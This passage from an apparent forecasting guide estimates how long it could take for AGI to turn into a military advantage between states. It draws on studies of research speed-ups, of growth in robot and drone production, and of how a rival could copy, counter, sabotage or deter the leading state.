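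Factors other than physical experiments also delay research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 400 social scientists received a coding agent. After six months they had started 14 per cent more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Social scientists seldom need a laboratory, so something else was holding up the papers. Part of the reason may be that six months is a short time to finish a paper.

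Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how more capable AI could affect scientific output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), automating all non-physical work would multiply output 15 to 16 times in some computational fields. The gain would be three or four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical tasks. If those tasks took as long as before, a single project could go at most 2.5 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The model's figure is probably higher because it measures output on a fixed budget, and a laboratory could use the money it saved on non-physical work to hire more people for physical tasks. With today's AI, the modelled gain is about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry.

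Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98 per cent of the scientists they surveyed who use ChatGPT expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The scientists' most common reason was that AI would help them finish research tasks faster, but this would speed up discovery only if those tasks were causing the delay.

The evidence makes a tenfold speed-up believable for software, simulation and data analysis. For research that depends on experiments, a two- to fourfold speed-up is more plausible until AI can also run the laboratory. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist quoted by Hall, says automated laboratories can so far handle little beyond some chemistry experiments. None of these studies measured how fast an army rewrites its doctrine, so speed-ups for the later stages are still guesses.

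### When urgency cuts the waiting

Some of the delay between designing a technology and using it is a choice. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Instant design would have saved at most two days. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years, and governments and companies saved most of that time by overlapping the stages of development and paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They still ran the final trial, with about 30,000 volunteers.

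Ukraine could cut its drone testing even more sharply, partly because it could test drones in combat. A state preparing for a future war can't try its weapons on the enemy, so it loses more information when it skips a test.

Peacetime rivalry seems to have a weaker effect than war, as the Pentagon's slow adoption of Grok suggests. Fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would probably push governments harder. They would be most willing to skip tests on cheap, replaceable weapons. Skipping tests makes little sense for a disarming nuclear strike, which has to work almost perfectly.

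Skipping tests can lose more time than it saves. Before the Second World War, the US Navy rarely tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads, partly to save money. In combat the torpedo ran too deep, exploded early or hit ships without exploding. The Navy did not fix all the faults until the autumn of 1943, almost two years after Pearl Harbor. AI could make such failures worse. Thousands of drones may run the same software, so a single fault, or a trick the enemy discovers, could disable all of them on the same day.

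Suppose that skipping a trial saves a year, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault that takes two years to fix after fielding. The expected saving is 1 − (0.3 × 2) = 0.4 years, but if the fault occurs, the working weapon arrives a year later than it would have with the trial. A forecast should include both outcomes, because the state might go to war believing that its weapons work.

### Choosing a speed-up for each stage

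An analyst can estimate the effect of AI in five steps:

1. Split each stage into thinking and waiting. A published schedule of a similar programme is a better source than intuition.
2. Choose a speed-up for the thinking, and name the evidence for it. Results from software support a high figure for software, but not for sea trials. If computing power is scarce, the figure should be lower.
3. Decide separately how much the waiting could shrink, because designs fail less often, stages overlap or a government accepts more risk. Include the delay if an untested weapon fails.
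4. Give each figure a range, and estimate it again for each takeoff speed. These figures replace the invented doubling in the earlier takeoff example. Using both would count the same help twice.
5. Recalculate the critical path.

The table applies this to the missile example, using invented splits between time spent thinking and time spent waiting. It keeps production at three years because production needs a separate estimate that accounts for automated factories.

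| Stage | Years today | Of which thinking | Thinking ten times as fast | Waiting also halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Development | 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Testing and approval | 1 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Training, doctrine and integration | 2 | 0.4 | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| Production | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, with training alongside production** | **5.5** | | **4.5** | **3.8** |

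AI does the thinking ten times as fast in all three stages, but development as a whole becomes only 2.7 times as fast, testing 1.4 times and training 1.2 times. The faster training doesn't change when the missiles enter service, because the factories still need three years. Dividing the whole 5.5 years by ten would put the missiles in service after about seven months, before the factories had finished a quarter of them.

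## Estimating how fast weapons could be produced

AGI might design a missile in weeks, but the state would still have to manufacture it. In the missile example, production accounts for three of the 4.5 years that remain once AI does the cognitive work. Production will also be slow for most other end points that need large numbers of weapons. Lavelle writes in his Modern War Institute article that after a design is finished, factories must reconfigure their assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople, and general-purpose robots are still too clumsy for much of the work.

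To estimate the production stage, an analyst needs to know how much factories make now, how fast that could grow, and how much the end point requires.

### What factories make now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate the world's output of drones and robots:

| Product | Made in 2025 | Time to double at the 2022–2025 pace |
|---|---|---|
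| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth figure for humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future because it starts from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robot arms, which already do a lot of factory work, have the slowest growth.

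Denain and Rivière also estimate how many robots the world could produce if they suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. They assume that people still run the factories, so their estimate is a baseline without AGI's help. By the end of 2030, the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones and at least 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Humanoids are harder to produce because their joints need precision gearboxes called reducers, and today's supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

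These are world totals, and the United States makes few of the drones. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, expects Ukraine to make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026. His programme will have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). Metz thinks getting from zero to 200,000 is much harder than growing after that.

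### Chinese components

The Pentagon programme's first large order ran late. Eleven companies were supposed to deliver 22,320 drones within four and a half months, but after more than five months they had delivered 13,440 and only three had finished (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips from outside China, since American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese ones.

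Ukraine's drone makers depend on Chinese parts. One Ukrainian manufacturer estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut output by a similar amount, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026). The share of Ukraine's imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026, but many of the parts now arriving from Poland and the Czech Republic were probably made in China.

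China has already used this leverage. In 2024 it suspended battery exports to the American drone maker Skydio, which had to ration them, according to CEPA's *Breaking Free From China's Drone Ecosystem Is Harder Than You Think*. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, reports that China also limits or closely scrutinises Ukraine's access to permanent magnets, which electric motors need.

The American supply base may be wider than these cases suggest. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counts about 36 American companies making drone airframes with 3D printing or similar methods, and 17 making flight-control hardware and software. But these counts don't measure how many parts the companies can make, and producing drones with American airframes also depends on the supply of motors.

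For a war between the United States and China, the analyst should start from what American and allied factories could make without Chinese parts. If losing those parts cut output by 60 per cent, production would need 1.3 doublings just to return to its previous level.

### The industrial explosion

AGI could make factories grow much faster than in the past. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, divides this growth into three stages.

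**AI directs human workers.** People wear cameras and microphones so that AI can tell them how to do each task better, and AI also plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains give about ten times today's physical output. Davidson and Hadshar think this could happen within a few years because it needs no new robots.

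**Automated factories build more automated factories.** Robots gradually replace people until a network of factories can make every part of itself, and its growth no longer depends on the number of human workers.

**Nanotechnology** uses tiny machines to build things from very small components. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar use animals such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as a guide to the possible speed.

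The tenfold figure for the first stage looks high for a whole economy. Ten times as much output would need far more steel, electricity and machinery, and better instructions for workers can't supply all of that within a few years. A tenfold increase is more believable for a single weapon, because a government can give one factory the materials it needs.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that automated factories could at first copy themselves about once a year. The first of their two methods compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing could copy itself in about two years. They think this figure is slightly optimistic, but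 they also think better management by AI could make the process two to four times as fast.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A simple calculation gives about five months. The paper raises this to one or two years, partly because the robots would also have to build factories, and then halves it on the assumption that skilled staff account for half the cost of making a robot and that AI could do their work.

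Neither method is precise, and the note's appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years". According to the appendix, output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### An estimate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure with much more detailed data. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published by AI Frontiers, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery needs steel. Other tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. From these, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and industry reinvested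 everything it made:

**doubling time = 0.69 ÷ yearly growth rate**

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, the first of his technical posts on the subject, Binder tests how much each assumption matters. The table gives some of his results:

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with equipment used as much as today | 1.1 years |
| The same, but including the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years |
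| Factories also run around the clock | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy also cost more, and construction takes time | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method. Both estimates also assume that machines can do all the physical work, which may not be true when cognitive AGI arrives. Binder expects AI that can do every remote job to also be able to operate robots, but robots would still be scarce at first.

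The economy would also need several years to reach its fastest growth rate. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output today and would make up 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. He models this shift in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, using electricity production as a rough measure of the economy's size. If factories ran around the clock, the country reinvested half of its output and new capital took six months to come into use, electricity production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

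### Could it be faster or slower?

Some readers think these estimates underrate superintelligence. Binder's basic calculation uses the production methods of 2017, which suit human workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* he removes offices and other things only people need, adopts cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and makes other changes that require no new technology. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An engineer who commented on that post had calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for a machine shop a fifth of the normal size, because many industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller. Other critics think superintelligence might go straight to nanotechnology, which would make the speed of robot factories irrelevant.

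Nobody has built a factory that copies itself at any of these speeds. The four-to-eight-month estimate uses methods that have worked somewhere, while the case for nanotechnology rests mostly on evidence from biology. An analyst might give doubling times of less than six months a small probability, and assign most of that probability to the fast-takeoff scenario.

The case for slower growth is about physical and political obstacles:

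- **Mines.** Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so Binder finds that even much higher metal costs would slow growth little. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of raw materials have never stopped economic growth before. But growth has never been this fast, and new mines would have to open just as quickly.
- **Permits.** The Part 3 estimate assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory delays entirely. That is believable in a total war but not in an ordinary year. In Part 1, if buildings take effect two years after the investment, the doubling time rises to about 1.4 years.
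- **Machine tools.** Factories need them to make robots, and robot makers would be competing for a small supply at the start.
- **Energy.** Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years than one.

A single missing input could limit production more than averages suggest. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", in which unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output limited by the others. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers. His reply works for labour, but retrained office workers can't replace a missing magnet or reducer. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* raised the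 same worry about advanced chips. Binder was sceptical but had not investigated it in detail.

The person who cross-posted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the tables show what a fully automated economy could do if its owners reinvested heavily, and a country might spend the gains on housing instead. A reasonable working assumption is one doubling every two years once robots can do most factory work, with an optimistic case of one year and a pessimistic case of five.

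### From doublings to years

The number of doublings needed for a given amount of growth is:

**doublings = log(growth needed) ÷ log(2)**

Hundredfold growth takes 6.6 doublings. In the last column below, the first two doublings follow the slow start in Binder's electricity model, and each later one is assumed to take 20 months, his estimate for an economy that reinvests half its output.

| Growth needed | Doublings | One doubling a year | One every two years | With a slow start |
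|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times | 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 14.3 years |

Growth might also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar think robots would become cheaper as factories made more of them, so the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings of output. If it doubled after every three, starting from one doubling of output a year, hundredfold growth would take about 4.7 years instead of 6.6. This makes little difference to a state that needs only four times its current output, because it would reach that level before the first speed-up.

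### Converting existing factories

Weapons are a small part of most economies, so their output can grow much faster than the economy. Suppose a state spends $2.6 billion a year on drones, about 0.1 per cent of what American manufacturing produces. A hundredfold increase would take about 10 per cent of manufacturing, which a government could in principle redirect without any economic growth.

Past wars give an idea of the speed. The growth rates below come from Denain and Rivière:

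| Weapon | Yearly growth after demand surged | Time to grow tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5 times | 1.5 years |
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9 times | 3.6 years |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times | 4.3 years |

A fully automated economy that doubled every year would take 3.3 years to grow tenfold. The wartime United States increased its output of tanks and fighters faster than that with human workers. Its car factories already had buildings, power and trained staff. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant could switch to robots in 6 to 10 months, whereas a new factory would take two years or more in most Western countries. In China a new factory can take as little as 6 to 9 months, so conversion saves less time there.

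Converting existing factories can multiply weapons output only a few times over, because a country eventually runs out of suitable factories. Conversion also can't supply missing components. American production of synthetic rubber grew even faster than production of tanks, but the rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and plenty of government money.

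Binder found that reusing existing buildings and equipment would bring forward the first doubling of electricity by a few months at most. This is consistent with the wartime record because in his model civilian living standards stay at today's level and the goal is to expand the whole economy, while a government at war could halt car production and needs only more weapons.

Conversion takes longer to begin in peacetime. Betz (2026) reports in *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford to scale US military drone* that in November 2026 the Pentagon was in preliminary talks with General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Magna about making drone components. Profit margins were one of the obstacles. Chilton (2026), in *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones*, adds that nobody had signed a deal and that neither GM nor Ford would assemble complete drones.

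### How much growth an end point needs

A state needs a certain number of weapons, and it can accumulate them while its factories are still growing. Suppose it makes 200,000 drones a year and needs five million. At its current rate that would take 25 years, but its factories don't have to become 25 times as productive:

**time to build the stock = doubling time × log₂(1 + 0.69 × stock needed ÷ (current yearly output × doubling time))**

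If output doubles every year, the state has its five million drones after 4.2 years, and its factories are by then producing about 18 times as fast as at the start. If output doubles every two years, it takes 6.5 years, and output grows only tenfold. Ukraine's factories, at 500,000 a month, could make the same number in ten months.

A long war also requires a high rate of production, to replace losses.

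The same formula can update the missile example. Suppose the three years of production consist of one year to prepare the factory and two years of steady output. If output doubled every year instead, those two years would shrink to 1.25, and the total lag would fall from 4.5 years to about 3.8. Preparing the factory in eight months as well would reduce the lag to 3.4 years. An order this small is finished before exponential growth has much effect, so preparing the factory sooner saves almost half as much time as doubling its output every year.

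The growth figures in the next table are judgements and depend heavily on what the state already owns.

| End point | What factories have to supply | Growth in output it might need |
|---|---|---|
| An edge in cyber operations | Nothing new, if the state has enough chips | None |
| Superiority in one theatre | Missiles, drones and ammunition for one region | 2 to 20 times |
| General conventional superiority | Weapons for several regions, and replacements throughout a long war | 10 to 100 times |
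| Neutralising a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and launchers | Possibly nothing, if existing sensors and weapons are good enough; otherwise thousands of new sensors | None to 10 times |
| Neutralising a nuclear deterrent with missile defence | Far more interceptors than any state has now | 100 times or more |

Production limits would have little effect on cyber operations, better war planning, software updates for existing drones or a method of finding submarines in recordings a navy already has. For these, the analyst can set the production stage close to zero, and the forecast doesn't depend on whether an industrial explosion happens. Missile defence against a great power depends on an industrial explosion more than any other route in the table. At one doubling every two years, the defence would need more than 13 years of growth after robots could do most factory work, even if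 the interceptors were ready to build on the first day.

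## Allowing for the rival's response

The military balance depends on both sides, so one state's lag is not enough to date a shift in it. The earlier formula for a head start in the field gives the leader's window, which is the time during which the state that reached the AI milestone first has the new forces and its rival does not:

**leader's window = AI lead + (rival's lag − leader's lag)**

Suppose the leader reaches AGI nine months before its rival but needs five years to turn it into fielded forces, while the rival needs only three:

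**0.75 + (3 − 5) = −1.25 years**

The result is negative, so the rival fields its forces first. If the leader reached AGI at the start of 2032, it would field its forces at the start of 2037. The rival would reach AGI in October 2032 and field its forces by October 2035. With these lags, the leader would need an AI lead of more than two years to field its forces first.

The table varies the example. All the figures are invented.

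| Case | AI lead | Leader's lag | Rival's lag | Leader's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is better prepared | 0.75 years | 5 years | 3 years | −1.25 years |
| Both are equally prepared | 0.75 years | 5 years | 5 years | 0.75 years |
| The leader is better prepared | 0.75 years | 3 years | 5 years | 2.75 years |
| Both are equally prepared, but the rival steals the AI after three months | 0.25 years | 5 years | 5 years | 0.25 years |

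A positive window may still be too short to matter. The illustrative Taiwan forecast requires the advantage to last two years, and only the third case meets that condition. Governments also need time to recognise an advantage and decide what to do with it, which could use up most of a nine-month window.

The AI lead can also grow or shrink after the milestone, depending partly on how much the rival can copy.

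### When an early lead grows

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this question for RAND. A "decisive economic advantage" is a situation in which an early lead in AI keeps widening the income gap between two countries or blocs until the follower can no longer catch up. The model tracks three main gaps between them:

- **Technology** is how capable each side's AI is. The gap closes as the follower copies the leader, and widens if the leader learns more from using AI more widely. It may also widen by itself, if better AI speeds up AI research.
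- **Deployment** is how much of the economy uses AI. Better AI encourages wider use, which increases the leader's advantage, but the follower also adopts AI over time.
- **Hardware** is the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, while the follower builds its own. If the leader runs short of hardware, it can't deploy AI as widely as it would like.

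In some runs the model also tracks a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machinery.

An early lead can grow even if the technology gap would close by itself. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if:

**learning from deployment × extra deployment from better AI > closing rate of the technology gap × closing rate of the deployment gap**

Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 20 per cent a year if nothing widened it. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the strengths of the two effects on the left are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows. So a modest change in how much a country learns from using AI could decide whether its rival catches up.

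Nobody knows how strong these effects would be, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from chosen ranges. Each run covered 20 years. The leader started with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

In about 20 per cent of the runs, the two sides converged. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, taking about 10 years on average. Of those runs, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a technology gap tends to widen by itself. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's.

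A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. With fast investment, 46 per cent of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 per cent after a 24-month one.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of what will happen. The number that controls whether a technology gap widens by itself could fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. About 62 per cent of that range is above zero, and in this model any value above zero makes the lead grow. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the choice of range. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter would be above zero, and more runs would probably have converged. To set the upper limit, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would survive copying by the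 follower, but nobody has measured that share for AGI.

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the ability to coerce others by force, so the 10-year average does not estimate the lag between AGI and a military shift. A state might win a regional war with a much smaller income gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace any worker and remains under its owners' control.

The model is more useful for thinking about when a rival has to act. Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The follower's strongest strategy combined limits on the leader's AI progress with limits on its chips and supply chains. At medium strength, these measures kept the gap below a hundredfold in 68 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of the runs with one. The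 first figure comes from fewer than a hundred runs, so it is less reliable. A follower that waits for a large income gap before responding may be too late if AI is rapidly improving itself.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson argues more directly for lasting dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. In an industrial explosion, growth could speed up as an economy got bigger, so the largest economy would pull away from the others.

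Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else, trading together, has 40 per cent. By the time the first bloc has grown tenfold, the others have grown only 2.5-fold, and its share has risen to 86 per cent without either side attacking the other or breaking an international rule.

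Trade makes this harder because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that level. If AGI raised America's share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of world output. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half.

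The leader would also depend on foreign goods, including the machines needed to make advanced chips. Davidson expects that it could reduce this dependence gradually, or accept a temporary fall in output. He thinks a much stronger objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology, and concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep that technology from spreading. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so German factories, for example, might build robots designed by American AI.

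This is a good argument that a large economic lead could last, but it doesn't show when it would become a military lead. Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

He and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest in Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* that having twice a rival's output could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If that figure comes from the historical pace of growth, it is a poor way to compare countries. By the same rule, the United States would already be nearly 120 years ahead of Russia, because its economy is about 15 times as large. The comparison makes more sense if the leader's output has doubled because of better technology, but the leader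 would still have to build the weapons.

The same conversation raises the possibility that an authoritarian state loses the race to AGI but still wins the race to industrial dominance. In the window formula, that state would reach the milestone late but have a short lag.

### Staying slightly behind

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a small lead in AI would be decisive. Suppose AI passes through a series of capability levels. A country with level-30 AI might easily defeat one with level-15 AI, but it doesn't follow that it could defeat one with level-29 AI. A rival may therefore be able to deny the leader a decisive advantage without catching up.

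Whether the leader can get far enough ahead depends partly on how hard each further improvement is. If adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, the leader has to work harder for each gain than a follower who copies it. A software intelligence explosion could temporarily reverse this.

Davidson's argument and the one in *Against racing to AGI* conflict less than they seem to. Both make the leader's advantage depend on how quickly the follower can copy its technology. The main difference is that Davidson considers a leader that succeeds in blocking the copying, while *Against racing to AGI* considers a rival that stays close enough to resist. The second situation seems more likely by default, because a whole government would have to work continuously to prevent copying, and a single mistake could leak the technology.

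But a small difference in AI could matter in some contests. One side's AI might find a flaw in a code or plan just early enough to trap the other side. In a war of missiles and factories, slightly better AI would probably matter less than having twice as many missiles.

### Copying and theft

Followers can learn a lot from public information. Davidson gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI announced it with a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer questions. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own AI on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, or take apart a robot or chip they have bought.

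Theft could shorten the lead even more. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale. Level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, but observers generally put AI companies at levels 2 to 3. According to the paper, quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get a company to level 4 or 5. A government that waits until AGI is close to start protecting its AI may therefore be too late.

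Stealing a model reduces the AI lead but doesn't shorten the rival's lag. In the earlier table, theft cuts the leader's window from nine months to three because the two lags are equal. If the leader's lag were two years shorter than the rival's, the same theft would still leave the leader a window of more than two years.

The leader can also respond, for example by keeping its best models secret, using AI to find weaknesses in its own security or restricting chip exports. An analyst should estimate the lead that would remain after both sides had acted, rather than subtracting only the effects of copying.

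### Countermeasures

The rival doesn't need the same weapon, and may not need AGI, to stop the leader's weapon from achieving the chosen end point. The window therefore closes when the rival matches the new force or finds a good enough counter to it, whichever comes first.

Suppose the leader fields large drone swarms at the start of 2035 and the rival fields its own at the start of 2038. The window would last three years if the rival has no defence against them until then, but only 18 months if it has enough jammers, decoys and cheap interceptors by mid-2036. If those defences are ready before the leader's swarms, there would be no window.

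*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), suggests what such defences might look like. It advises the US military to use AI in ways that take advantage of mass (having large numbers of forces), deception, mission command (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders) and cyber resilience. A rival could follow the same advice. Ten thousand cheap decoys might cause a better targeting AI to waste missiles, and units that can act without further orders are harder to paralyse by attacking headquarters.

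The rival can start work on a countermeasure as soon as it learns what it is facing. It may learn about a large weapons programme years in advance, but it may not learn about a secret cyber tool until it is too late.

AI could also help the leader defeat the countermeasures. If the leader can update its drones' software within a week to ignore decoys, the rival may have wasted years of decoy production. Countermeasures are more reliable when the leader would have to replace hardware to overcome them. The analyst should assume that each side will adapt at least once, especially for weapons whose performance depends mainly on software.

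### Sabotage and pre-emptive attack

A rival that can't match or counter the leader in time might try to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* lists sabotage, cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres among the rival's options. If both sides have equal lags, an attack that delays the leader by nine months would eliminate a nine-month lead.

Some strategists want to turn this threat into a stable form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that might give it dominance, so none would attempt such a project. If this worked, a state that was technically able to build superintelligence might never do so.

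A rival can respond only if it notices the danger. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice an American project and respond. An unexpected leap in capability could catch China off guard, although IAPS would find that surprising because AI progress has been fairly steady. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes such a surprise somewhat more plausible, particularly if companies keep their best models to themselves.

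The threat has other weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any single data centre, so attacks would probably only delay AI. If AI companies became good at resisting sabotage, their rivals might be left with only missiles. A government could then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

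Successful sabotage would usually delay the leader's forecast dates by months or a few years. A major war needs its own scenario, because it would change the lags on both sides.

A rival is more likely to attack when the leader's expected advantage is larger and more visible. A forecast that treats the leader's progress and the rival's decision to attack as independent would therefore overestimate the chance of a decisive advantage.

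### RAND's Rideout strategy

A country can also prepare to survive a period in which its rival has better AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

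Resilience might mean spreading computing power over more sites or storing spare equipment for the power grid. Such measures would make a first attack less likely to succeed and reduce the pressure to strike early. They might postpone or prevent a decisive advantage without changing the date of AGI.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats resilience and risk management as core to a competitive national AI strategy. A state that reaches AGI first but suffers repeated failures could lose its lead to a slower, more careful rival.

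An analyst can test how much the rival's response matters by running the forecast twice, once with the rival's current defences and once with a serious programme of preparation. If the preparations take three years and AGI arrives next year, they will do little to protect the rival when it arrives. But they might still be complete before the leader's factories have produced enough weapons to shift the military balance.

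### The chance that nobody gains a decisive advantage

A negative window can mean that the rival gains an advantage. In the first example, the rival is the only state with the new forces for 15 months. The forecast therefore needs three outcomes: the leader gains a decisive advantage, the rival does, or neither does.

There are several ways that neither side might gain a military advantage. They might field similar forces at nearly the same time, or countermeasures might cancel out the new weapons. Sabotage or a treaty might stop the projects, and a nuclear deterrent might survive everything the leader builds. Humans might also lose control of the AI. An intelligence explosion seems to offer the largest lead, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that it also makes this loss of control more likely.

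To use invented figures, an analyst might give the leader a 25 per cent chance of achieving superiority in one theatre, the rival 15 per cent and neither 60 per cent. The chance that neither succeeds should usually be lower for a brief cyber edge and higher for neutralising a nuclear deterrent. The analyst should reduce that chance if one side shows that it can keep its discoveries secret and field new weapons much faster than the other, and raise it if there is evidence of rapid copying or cheap countermeasures.

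If there is a 60 per cent chance that neither side ever gains a decisive advantage, the probability that one has done so can never rise above 40 per cent, however long the period the forecast covers. So there is no year by which such an advantage is more likely than not to have appeared. An analyst who gives a median date of 2045 would have to add "if it happens at all" and state the 60 per cent chance that it doesn't.

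## Combining the estimates into a forecast

The method so far gives an analyst two sets of probabilities, one for when AI reaches the milestone and one for how long the lag will last. The better way to combine them is to list every combination of date and lag and add up the probabilities for each resulting date. Simply adding the middle values of the two sets usually gives a date that is too early, and it leaves out the chance that the shift never happens.

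### A forecast by hand

All the figures in this example are invented. A real forecast would take the dates from forecasts of the chosen milestone and the lags from the stage-lag model. "No decisive advantage" covers every way AGI could fail to produce the end point, including a rival keeping up.

| | Lag of 2 years (20%) | Lag of 6 years (40%) | Lag of 12 years (20%) | No decisive advantage (20%) |
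|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI in 2028 (30%)** | 2030: 6% | 2034: 12% | 2040: 6% | 6% |
| **AGI in 2032 (30%)** | 2034: 6% | 2038: 12% | 2044: 6% | 6% |
| **AGI in 2040 (20%)** | 2042: 4% | 2046: 8% | 2052: 4% | 4% |
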